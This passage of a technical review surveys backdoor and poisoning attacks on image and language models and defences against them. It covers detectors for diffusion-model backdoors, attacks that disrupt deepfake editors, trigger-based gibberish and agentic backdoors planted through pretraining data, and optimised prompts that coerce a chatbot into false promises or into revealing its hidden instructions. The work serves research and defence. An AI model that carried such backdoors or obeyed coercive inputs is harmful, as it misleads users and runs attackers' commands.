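| Elijah | 15% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| TERD | 86% | 77% | 12% | 0% |
| PureDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 14% | 0% |

The limit on the size of the entries explains most of the difference. These defences work well against a visible stop sign but fail against a faint pattern spread over the picture. UIBDiffusion also escaped all three with a faint trigger. Chou and colleagues had tried two other defences against BadDiffusion. Pruning suspicious neurons worked only with carefully chosen settings, while clipping extreme values during generation looked more promising.

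Wang and colleagues examine the generation process instead of the trigger. In a normal run, the network's predicted noise changes little from one denoising step to the next. When a trigger takes effect, the prediction jumps at certain steps. Their detector raises an alarm if the mean squared difference between consecutive predictions exceeds a limit at any step it checks. The limit for each step comes from 500 clean prompts and allows relatively more variation at steps where the normal differences are small and stable.

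The detector does not need the model's weights. It is meant for an outside auditor, who gets logs of predicted noise from the company that runs the model. Once the auditor has identified a suspicious prompt, the company can repair the model. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the unknown trigger, and a different image model provides examples of what the pictures should look like. The company then retrains the suspect model, mainly on the steps where the jumps occurred.

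| Attack | Detection accuracy, NaviT2I (best earlier detector on average) | Detection accuracy, *Backdoor Sentinel* | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-word trigger | 0.914 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 0.745 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| EvilEdit ("beautiful dog" gives a zebra) | 0.634 | 0.744 | 0.468 | 0.04 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.939 | 0.962 | – | – |
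| Backdoor through DreamBooth | 0.527 | 0.749 | 0.929 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.751 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.015 |

The repair hardly affected ordinary prompts, for which the average FID was 42.9 before and 42.4 after. In the EvilEdit case, it also restored the correct meaning of "beautiful dog", while other methods remove the phrase's link to the zebra without restoring that meaning. The main tests did not include BadBlocks or TooBad, and all the triggers were in the prompt, so the results do not show whether the detector would pick up a faint pattern in the starting noise.

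An average accuracy of 0.861 is also too low for checking every request to a busy service. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a trigger and the detector is wrong equally often on clean and triggered requests. In 10,000 requests, it would probably catch the one real case and raise about 1,400 false alarms. The auditor would have to look through the pictures from the flagged requests to find the real one. The detector also cannot find a backdoor until someone has used the trigger, because it examines requests rather than the model.

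## How can an attacker push the output away from the intended one without choosing a target?

Some attackers don't mind what a model produces, as long as it isn't what the user should have received. Someone who wants a forger's face-editing program to fail gains as much from a smeared face as from a green one. The search then needs no target image. The attacker makes the distance between the attacked output and the intended one as large as possible:

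$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} d\left(G(x+\delta),\, G(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input image, $\delta$ the change to it, $G$ the model and $\epsilon$ the limit on the change. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) uses one form for attacks on VAEs with and without a target. It calls the attack without a target "unsupervised". In the "supervised" version, the attacker instead minimises the distance between the model's result for the changed image and its result for a target image. Either version can compare output images or latent codes.

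### Why the change to the input needs a limit

Kos and colleagues, whose main attacks all had targets, also tried their latent attack without one. They altered an image to move its code as far as possible from the original's. This usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example. They attributed this to the loss being unbounded, since the distance between two codes can always grow.

Suppose an encoder turns the number $x$ into the code $3x$, and the attacker minimizes a loss equal to $\lambda$ times the size of the change to $x$, minus the distance the code moves. Increasing $x$ by $\delta$ moves the code by $3\delta$ and gives a loss of $(\lambda - 3)\delta$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the loss keeps falling as $\delta$ grows, so the search never stops. If $\lambda$ is 4, the best choice is to leave $x$ unchanged. With a target, the loss can't keep falling forever, because the distance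 to the target can't go below zero. Without one, the attacker can set a fixed limit on the change instead. If the limit is 0.1, the best attack moves the code by 0.3.

The limit also defines what counts as an attack. Without it, the attacker could replace a picture of a kitten with a picture of a car, and the model would correctly reconstruct the car.

### Breaking a face editor

In *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked image-translation GANs, whose generators take a picture and return an edited version. They were responding to DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. It soon went offline, but its source code was already public. As with PhotoGuard, the "attacker" is the person trying to protect a photograph.

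The researchers trained six face editors. Four were CycleGANs, which learn from two unpaired collections, such as smiling and frowning faces. The other two used pix2pix and pix2pixHD, which need matching pairs of pictures.

Their first idea was to use the GAN's own discriminator, much as attacks on classifiers use the classifier's own loss. This gave poor results. They suggest that a fully trained discriminator reacts only to the subtle differences that still separate generated pictures from real ones, so its gradient gives little guidance on how to ruin a picture. Random noise didn't work either. Two simpler objectives did:

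- The distorting attack maximises $\|G(x^*) - G(x)\|^2$, the distance between the attacked output and the normal edit. It produces blurred and disfigured faces.
- The nullifying attack minimises $\|G(x^*) - x\|^2$, the distance between the attacked output and the original photograph. The editor then returns the picture more or less unedited.

Each attack ran for 100 rounds and could change every colour value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 51 of the usual 255 steps and three times PhotoGuard's limit, so "imperceptible", the researchers' word for such perturbations, is too strong.

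They scored both attacks on similarity and distortion. The similarity score is higher when the output is closer to the original photograph, and the distortion score is higher when the attack changes the output more than it changes the input.

| Editor | Similarity, nullifying | Similarity, distorting | Distortion, nullifying | Distortion, distorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile to frown | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
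| Black hair to blond | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Hair to bald | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Adding glasses | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Black hair to blond, pix2pix | 0.27 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Black hair to blond, pix2pixHD | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The scores are useful for comparing attacks on one model, but their absolute size means little. The distortion score divides the logarithm of one distance by the logarithm of another, so it depends on the unit of measurement. If the input changes by 100 and the output by 1,000, the score is 0.5. In units a tenth as large, the same attack scores 0.33.

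### Is the unedited picture a chosen target?

For the two editors that change or remove hair in a single step, the nullifying attack has almost as high a distortion score as the distorting attack. This makes sense because a photograph with black hair is far from the same photograph with blond hair, even if both look natural. For frowns, which change only a small part of the face, the nullifying attack scores zero. An evaluator who measures only the distance from the intended output therefore can't tell a ruined face from a photograph that the editor failed to change.

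By the criteria used here, the nullifying attack has a chosen target. The attacker knows before the search starts which picture the model should produce, and the search stops when the model produces it. This is true even though the target differs for every photograph, as it does for the street scenes in which only the pedestrians disappear. The target is an ordinary portrait, so it also lies inside the data domain.

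Yeh and colleagues recommend the nullifying attack to people who want viewers to see the correct picture, and the distorting attack to those who want the forgery to be obvious. Someone with the first aim would not be content with a disfigured face. Some users, however, only want the edit to fail, and for them the original photograph is just a convenient target, like the grey image in PhotoGuard.

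When the researchers looked for one perturbation that would work against all four CycleGANs, the nullifying attack still worked consistently, but the distorting attack became weaker. They think this is because the nullifying attack pushes all four models' outputs toward the same target, the original photograph, while the distorting attack pushes each output in a different direction, and the pushes partly cancel out. Someone protecting a photograph without knowing which program a forger will use may therefore do better to choose a target.

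Yeh and colleagues also varied the limit on the perturbation and found abrupt changes in the output. Tabacof and colleagues had found only a gradual trade-off in VAEs, so image-translation GANs may be easier to disrupt than VAEs. The damage from the distorting attack levelled off at larger limits.

### How often does it work?

*Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) counts an output as disrupted if it differs from the normal edit by at least 0.05. The paper calls this measure a norm, but the values it reports only make sense as average squared differences on a scale from about −1 to 1. On that reading, the threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 29 colour steps. The usual limit on the perturbation is also 0.05, but it is not a squared value, so it corresponds to about 6 steps.

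| Model | Disrupted after one step | Disrupted after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, hair colour, gender and age | 100% | 100% |
| GANimation, facial expressions | 0% | 34.9% |
| GANimation, limit raised to 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% |
| pix2pixHD, street scenes | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, zebras to horses | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, photographs to Monet paintings | 22% | 100% |

GANimation held out best. It edits only the parts of a face that an internal mask selects.

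Ruiz and colleagues also compared the search without a target with searches towards a fixed picture. On StarGAN, pushing away from the normal edit moved the output by 1.57. Aiming for a white picture moved it by 0.69, random noise by 0.53 and a black picture by 0.34. The comparison favours the first attack because that attack maximises the quantity the test measures, though an all-black picture would be just as useless to a forger. Pushing away from the original photograph moved the output almost as far (1.44) and saves the attacker from computing the normal edit first.

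The threshold can miss attacks that succeed in preventing an edit. In a further experiment, Ruiz and colleagues tried to make the editor return the photograph unchanged. The normal edits differed from the photographs by only 0.0215 on average, and the attack reduced this to less than 0.0001, so the edits had practically vanished. But a typical unedited photograph is less than 0.05 away from the intended edit, so the test for disruption would count most of these attacks as failures.

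A protector also doesn't know whether a forger will add a smile or close the person's eyes. A perturbation computed for the wrong edit disrupted only 46% of outputs. When the program switched to a different edit in each round of the search, the rate rose to 76%, higher than the 69% for a perturbation computed for the correct edit alone.

The developer of a face editor can try to resist such attacks. Ruiz and colleagues blurred the input and trained StarGAN's two networks on attacked pictures (adversarial training). Against an attacker who knew about the blur, each defence alone still let through 88–89% of the strongest attacks, and the two together let through 37%. Blur works much better against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but an attacker can prepare for it by cycling through several kinds of blur during the search. *MagDR* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) instead reconstructs the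 disrupted photograph before editing it, so that the editor works again.

*DeepFake Disrupter* (2022) reports that deepfakes that look clearly distorted to people can still fool programs that detect deepfakes. An attacker who wants a detector to flag the result therefore needs to include the detector in the objective, because maximizing the distance from the intended output is not enough.

### Maximum damage and the robustness of VAEs

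In a VAE, the intended output is the normal reconstruction of a picture. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced a "maximum damage" attack that moves the reconstruction as far from the normal one as possible. They used it to study what makes a VAE robust.

They first had to define robustness. A classifier is robust around an image if no small change alters the label. A VAE's reconstruction changes gradually instead, and the noise in its encoder makes it vary slightly even when the picture stays the same. Camuto and colleagues therefore call a model $f$ "$r$-robust" to a change $\delta$ if the output is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$:

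$$P\left(\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le r\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The robustness margin $R(x)$ is the size up to which every change meets this condition. For small changes, the researchers prove a lower bound:

$$R(x) \ge \frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p_r)}{\|J(x)\|}$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the encoder's noise in one entry of the code. The Jacobian $J$ describes how much the code changes when the picture changes. The term $p_r$ is the probability that the noisy reconstruction of the unattacked picture lies within a distance $r$ of its noise-free reconstruction, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations.

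The bound makes intuitive sense because the decoder learns during training to reconstruct the picture from noisy codes, so an attack does little harm if it shifts the code only slightly compared with the noise. More noise and a less sensitive encoder therefore both make the model harder to attack.

Too much noise degrades the model, however. Suppose the smallest $\sigma_i$ is 0.1, the size of the Jacobian is 0.5 and $p_r$ is 0.975, which corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. The guaranteed margin is 0.1 × 1.96 / 0.5 ≈ 0.39. Doubling the noise doubles the margin to 0.78 if $p_r$ stays the same. But if the extra noise lowers $p_r$ to 0.6, the margin shrinks to 0.10. If $p_r$ falls below 0.5, the VAE isn't robust even without an attack.

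The proof assumes that the attack changes only the centre of the encoder's distribution, not the amount of noise. Camuto and colleagues checked this with maximum-damage attacks on digits, clothes and CIFAR10 photographs, and most of the damage came from moving the centre. They also trained VAEs with extra noise in the encoder, and the measured margins grew as predicted.

### Smoother VAEs and what they cost

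Camuto and colleagues show that a developer can make a VAE's encoder noisier and less sensitive by increasing the weight of the loss term that keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior. A VAE trained this way is called a β-VAE, where β is the weight. Researchers originally used the method to disentangle the latent code, so that each entry would control one recognisable feature, such as hair colour. When Camuto and colleagues compared digit models with β at 0.1, 1 and 10, those with a larger β resisted maximum damage attacks better. If β is too large, the code carries so little information that the reconstructions fail.

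Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, had already found that disentangling protects VAEs against attacks with a chosen target but makes their reconstructions worse. They reduced this loss of quality by using hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent codes. But hierarchy alone is not a reliable defence, since Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak report successfully attacking a deep hierarchical VAE in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021).

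In their 2022 paper, Kuzina and colleagues retested disentangling on single-layer VAEs, using attacks without a target. They chose the most robust of three values of β for each case, ran ten attacks on each of 50 pictures, and compared the reconstructions before and after each attack. A similarity of 1 means the attack had no effect. In the table, the attacks could change each colour value by up to 0.2, and the error is for ordinary reconstructions.

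| Model | Digits: similarity | Digits: error | Clothes: similarity | Clothes: error | Coloured digits: similarity | Coloured digits: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.36 | 579 | 0.47 | 814 | 0.19 | 261 |
| β-VAE | 0.50 | 824 | 0.41 | 1,021 | 0.50 | 366 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.46 | 828 | 0.42 | 980 | 0.23 | 366 |
| Plain VAE with correction | 0.76 | 478 | 0.54 | 764 | 0.90 | 206 |

β-TCVAE penalises statistical dependence among the entries of the code. Both disentangling methods helped on digits but did slightly worse than the plain VAE on clothes, and they raised the ordinary reconstruction error by 20–43% throughout. A developer who pays this price can't count on getting robustness in return.

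The last row shows Kuzina and colleagues' own defence, which leaves the trained model unchanged. The attack misleads the encoder, but the altered picture still looks like the original. The defender can therefore start from the encoder's bad code and search for codes that the decoder would turn into something closer to the altered picture. Kuzina and colleagues do this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves step by step towards more probable codes. They tried up to 1,000 steps per picture, and more steps make the VAE slower to use.

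The correction also makes unattacked pictures harder to classify from their codes, a drawback the researchers play down. They say that performance on unattacked inputs does not suffer, but this is true only of the reconstructions. When a simple classifier read the corrected codes, its accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 on digits, from 0.78 to 0.56 on clothes and from 1.00 to 0.42 on coloured digits. The correction therefore suits compression better than classification. An attacker who knew about the correction found it much harder to do damage, although the researchers tested only one search method and note that stronger ones exist.

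Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, worried about this kind of gap. Several defences for classifiers had looked good in tests until somebody designed a better attack. They therefore limit how steeply the encoder and decoder can respond, which gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor $a$ and the encoder by at most $b$, and the encoder's noise has a fixed size $\|\sigma\|$, the output stays within $r$ with probability at least $p$ for changes up to

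$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-p)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

With $r = 10$, $p = 0.5$, $\|\sigma\| = 0.5$ and both factors at 1, the guarantee covers changes up to 7, but with both factors at 2 it covers only changes up to 1.7. A second formula sometimes gives a larger value. The developer can choose all these numbers before training, whereas Camuto and colleagues' margin depends on quantities that can be measured only after training. The guarantee concerns only distance, so the developer still has to decide whether a picture at a distance of 10 shows the same thing.

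### When a small change to a prompt removes the subject

In a text-to-image model, the attacker changes the prompt instead of a picture, and both parts of the objective need adjusting. Many different pictures satisfy the same prompt, so it is better to measure success with a classifier that checks whether the requested subject still appears than by the distance between two pictures. The attack must also make the model miss the subject more often than it does without an attack.

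The limit is harder to define for a text prompt. An attacker can count changed letters, but changing one letter turns "cat" into "car", and a car is then the correct output. A misspelling that any reader would still understand as "cat" is a fairer test. The limit therefore has to restrict the change in meaning, which has no agreed unit like the colour step. The search is also less direct because a letter can't change by a small fraction. An attacker has to compare whole candidate prompts or use gradients only as a rough guide to promising replacements.

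### Poisoning without a target

An attacker who interferes with training could in principle use the same objective and make the poisoned model $G'$ differ as much as possible from the clean model $G$ on the same inputs. For a plain GAN, this can be pointless, because redirecting a model matters only if somebody expects a certain output. Suppose the attacker publishes a generator that returns $G(-z)$ for the code $z$. Nearly every code now gives a different face, but $-z$ is as likely as $z$ under a standard normal distribution, so users get the same faces equally often. They lose nothing unless they had saved particular codes.

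Anti-DreamBooth provides the best evidence that untargeted poisoning can work. Its perturbations only raise the model's error and don't aim at any particular face. But fine-tuning is an unusually favourable case because the attacker may supply all the pictures. The near-random outputs after many Nightshade attacks are weaker evidence, since each attack had a target and the general collapse was a side effect.

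An attacker who controls the whole training process has little reason not to choose a target. A loss that only rewards distance from the intended output has the same weakness as Kos and colleagues' untargeted attack. Even an attacker who only wants meaningless output can pick one such output as the target, which gives a stable loss with a minimum at zero. The victim would also notice a model that fails on every request, so the attacker has to make the failure depend on a trigger. Once the attacker has built a trigger, a devil's face is no harder to produce than a random smear and is more useful to anyone who wants to embarrass the model's owner. An untargeted attack makes more sense for people who can only contribute data and want to discourage its use, because they gain from any failure and have less control over which one occurs.

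## Do the same goals apply to language models?

If a user asks a chatbot whether Texas is larger than California, the correct answer is yes. An attacker could make the chatbot give a muddled answer, claim that California is larger, output a fixed series of numbers, or produce a string of meaningless characters. Sun and colleagues' three results all have counterparts here, and the chosen target can again lie inside or outside what the request calls for. Text requires different measures because it has no pixels to compare and FID does not apply to it.

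| Result | Example | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intended answer at lower quality | A vague answer, or a correct one with wrong figures | Accuracy on test questions, ratings by people or by another model |
| Chosen answer, plausible but false | "California is larger" | Probability of the chosen answer, similarity in meaning to the chosen claim |
| Chosen output foreign to the task | A fixed series of numbers | Overlap with the chosen text |
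| Any output unlike the intended one | Gibberish, or a reply about something else | Perplexity, ratings of relevance |

### How to measure broken text

For text, counting changed words is a poor substitute for the distance measures used for images. "Texas is larger than California" and "Texas is smaller than California" differ in one word out of five but have opposite meanings. "Yes, by about 100,000 square miles" shares no word with the first sentence but agrees with it. Evaluators therefore try to compare meanings. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used a semantic similarity score to check whether a model repeated the false claims they had planted in it. Such a score is useful only if it reliably distinguishes a claim from its opposite.

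For gibberish, the usual measure is perplexity. A second language model, the judge, reads the output and assigns a probability to each token $w_i$, given the tokens before it. For an output of $N$ tokens,

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The perplexity is 4 if the judge gives every token a probability of 25%, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of 1%. These probabilities depend on how ordinary the wording is, so a fluent false statement can score as well as a true one.

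Perplexity can also stay low when only part of an answer is damaged. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 90 each have a probability of ¼ and ten are random words, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its perplexity is only about 9, although a reader would find it badly garbled.

The same measure can test a whole model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports the ratio of the poisoned model's perplexity to the clean model's on the same clean text. This ratio shows whether poisoning has made the model worse at predicting ordinary language. It serves roughly the same purpose for text as FID does for images.

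### A trigger that produces gibberish

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents such an attack needs. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens.

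Larger models normally train on more text, and in this study each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

They gave each model the beginnings of 300 unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 on average. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's.

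The average rise of 200 in perplexity doesn't measure how often the backdoor worked. Perplexity could have risen by 200 on every prompt, or by 800 on a quarter of them and not at all on the rest. The percentage of outputs that failed, like the success rates for image models, would be easier to interpret.

The constant number of documents is surprising because in Nightshade the number of poisoned pictures grew in proportion to the clean pictures of the same subject. One likely reason for the difference is that every clean picture of a dog counteracts the poisoned ones, while clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken it.

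Souly and colleagues also continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

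By the criteria used for images, the gibberish attack aims for outputs unlike the intended one. The attacker chooses the kind of output but not a specific string, and every poisoned document contains different random tokens. The German text is closer to a chosen target, because it can be a good continuation in the wrong language.

People might also want a chatbot to produce gibberish as a defense. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, suggest that a publisher could put the trigger on its web pages. A chatbot that retrieved one of those pages to answer a question would then fail to produce anything useful. This would protect articles much as PhotoGuard protects photographs, provided that someone had first poisoned the chatbot's training data.

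### Does the behaviour survive later training?

Souly and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not give their gibberish models the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They also note that they tested only a few simple behaviours, and that more complex ones might need more poisoned data.

Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether poisoning survives later training, using models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset with fake conversations in which the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was random characters. They then trained the models on good example answers and on preferences between pairs of answers. With the trigger in the prompt, the finished chatbots produced gibberish in up to 100% of cases. A reply counted as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. Without the trigger,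 the replies' perplexity was indistinguishable from that of clean models.

Poisoning 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, still had a clear effect, but poisoning a tenth of that amount did not. Souly and colleagues found a threshold in the same range, with attacks succeeding at 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) and failing at 100 (about 168,000). The results agree only loosely, because the documents differed in form and probably in length.

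Other planted behaviours fared differently:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Largest model (parameters) | Later training | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 7 billion | Example answers, then preferences | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger | 6.9 billion | German questions with English answers | Almost 0% |
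| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Preference for one of two named things | 1.3 billion | Example answers | Under 15% of the original shift |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command after a trigger | 4 billion | Example answers, preferences, reinforcement learning | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger |

Souly and colleagues' test favours the defender because the later training corrected the behaviour the attacker had planted, by teaching the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. A developer who does not know about the backdoor has no reason to write such examples. However, Souly and colleagues intended this training as a stand-in for safety training, which does target known kinds of bad behaviour.

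The two studies from 2026 report conflicting results on model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoning public online discussions to make a model favour one of two competing names. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model. After instruction tuning, the difference was 7.4 points, so the model kept about 40% of the effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

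In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for models that later became agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands. With the more effective trigger, the smallest model ran the attacker's command on 13.1% of prompts, a larger one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. Scores on ordinary tasks did not reveal the backdoor, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean one 58.3%.

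In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% could therefore mean that a single attempt succeeds only 8% of the time. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The trigger may explain part of the disagreement. Anyone can ask a chatbot to compare two products, so ordinary training examples may gradually correct a bias between them. Training has no opportunity to correct the response to a trigger that never appears in those examples. However, the largest model in the table had 7 billion parameters, and these studies do not show whether the trends continue in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

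### Falsehoods that read well

Zhang and colleagues also planted beliefs that need no trigger. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and wrote 50 questions about each pair. They used 40 questions per pair in poisoned conversations that always gave the attacker's answer, and the other ten to test whether the belief carried over to new wordings. After all the later training, the models were still biased towards the attacker's choice. One model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both.

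To measure this, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to two prepared answers, one for each side. The attack succeeded if the attacker's answer was more probable. This method avoids the problem that a chatbot can phrase an answer in many ways, but a very small difference in probability can decide the result, and the model's own reply might match neither answer.

In medicine, such errors can hurt people. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added medical misinformation to training data. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine falsehoods led to 4.8% more harmful content. The attack required 2,000 articles, which a language model could write for five dollars. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on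 standard benchmarks.

The effect is small compared with the gibberish backdoor, which worked with the same number of poisoned tokens in a dataset of the same size. The clean data contain many correct statements about vaccines, and competition from these probably weakens the attack here too. But the falsehoods affect every user who asks about vaccines, without needing a trigger as the gibberish does.

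Unsurprisingly, the benchmarks did not reveal the attack. If an attacker makes a model get one more question wrong in a test of 1,000, its score falls by 0.1 percentage points, less than the normal variation between training runs. To detect the attack, a developer has to test the model on the poisoned subject, but usually does not know which subject that is.

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful output and that about one in five of its alarms was false. The check examines the finished text, so it works regardless of how the falsehood got into the model, but only for subjects that have a reliable database.

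Cleaning the training data is harder. Zhang and colleagues expect that a perplexity filter might catch random characters, but that most filters would miss false beliefs written in good English. Filtering out mentions of the attacker's subject may not be enough either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes data that made a model favour Catholicism. The researchers also adjusted the internal activations of the model that wrote the data to produce datasets that mentioned the subject much more openly, and these worked significantly less well. Something other than the visible mentions therefore made the poison effective, and a filter that removed only those mentions could leave it in place.

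Developers have one advantage over artists who protect their pictures. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors at several poison rates to find out which ones survive all of training.

### Inputs that control a finished model

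Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, studied evasion with a wide range of aims. Most attacks on language models up to then had tried to overcome safety training, and they wanted to show how much else an attacker could do. Their search looks for a sequence of tokens $x$ that solves

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x \in X}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(c_S \oplus x \oplus c_E \oplus t)\right]$$

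Here $c_S$ and $c_E$ are the text before and after the attack, $t$ is the output that the attacker wants, and $\oplus$ joins the pieces. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to produce $t$. Averaging over many contexts gives an attack that works in more than one conversation. The set $X$ restricts which tokens the attacker may use, much as a limit on visible changes restricts attacks on images.

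The search needs access to the model's weights. Most of the experiments used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023. Success is the share of the target text that appears in the reply, averaged over 50 replies.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| A fixed series of numbers | 100% |
| A false statement about who is president of the United States | 83% |
| A promise of a refund, against the model's instructions | 100% |
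| Disclosure of the hidden instructions | 90% |
| A reply that does not end | 6,019 tokens on average, up from 128 |

The numbers are an example of an output unrelated to the task. Without the attack, the probability that the model would produce them in reply to the same message was practically zero. Pasquini and colleagues could not make some GANs draw an unfamiliar picture because it lay outside the generator's range. A language model has no such limit, because it gives every sequence of tokens at least a little probability. Geiping and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can produce any behaviour that has a nonzero probability.

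Geiping and colleagues set up a chatbot for a car dealer and instructed it that its answers were legally binding and that it must never give refunds. Under attack, it promised a customer a full refund for a $100,000 Honda Civic. A similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version reached 41%.

The attack texts are mostly nonsense, which a reader would notice. Restricting the search to Chinese characters hides this from users who cannot read Chinese. In one scenario, such a user pastes the text into a chatbot to translate it, and the reply contains a link the attacker chose.

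An attacker may not need an optimised text. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that language models do not reliably resist illogical requests and will write medical misinformation even when they have the knowledge to spot the error. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns of instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note that the model reads during a task. It describes this danger as often more pressing than poisoned training data for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

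None of the aims that Geiping and colleagues list is to make a right answer slightly worse. An attacker could conceivably do this by lowering the probability of correct details while keeping the rest of the reply, and the user might never notice. A researcher would need many questions with known answers to show that the attack worked, because one vague reply could just as well be an ordinary mistake.

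### Where the classification strains

Most of these aims can be placed among Sun and colleagues' three results, but something is usually left over.

| Aim | Nearest result | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A chosen output inside the domain | The text is of high quality and still wrong |
| A false promise or a harmful link | A chosen output | The damage comes when somebody acts on it |
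| Ending the reply at once | A chosen output, which is empty | There is no text whose quality anyone could rate |
| A reply that does not end | An output unlike the intended one | The damage is the cost of producing it |
| Disclosure of hidden instructions | None, because the goal is theft | The theft consists of an altered output |

In text, quality covers both fluency and truth. A photograph of a person who does not exist can be excellent, since nobody expects it to be true, but an answer to a factual question has to be both well written and correct. The misinformation attacks on medical models damage only correctness. An evaluator therefore needs to score truth separately from fluency, because a fluency score alone would not detect these attacks.

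Attacks that cause endless output raise the computing costs of whoever owns the service. In Geiping and colleagues' experiment, the average reply under attack was 47 times as long as normal. The replies eventually turned into gibberish, but they would have cost as much if they had made sense. NIST's scheme fits this case better because it has a separate category for attacks on availability. The defence also differs from others in this field, because the owner can limit the length of a reply. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same attack could make a reply at most four times as long as the average, although it would still spoil the answer.

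As with image prompts, one request has many acceptable answers, and two good poems about autumn may share only their subject. An evaluator can check whether a reply is acceptable, but someone has to define which replies are. For the car dealer's chatbot, the owner does this in the instructions. "Yes, you can have a refund" would be a normal reply from a dealer with a different policy, so the sentence alone doesn't show that an attacker produced it.

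An agent's output may do damage when it is executed, even if the text looks normal. The backdoored agents in Hu and colleagues' experiments produce a short, valid command, and an evaluator who rated only its form would find no fault. The command fetches a program from a server that the attacker controls, so the attacker can later turn a harmless command into a destructive one without touching the model again.
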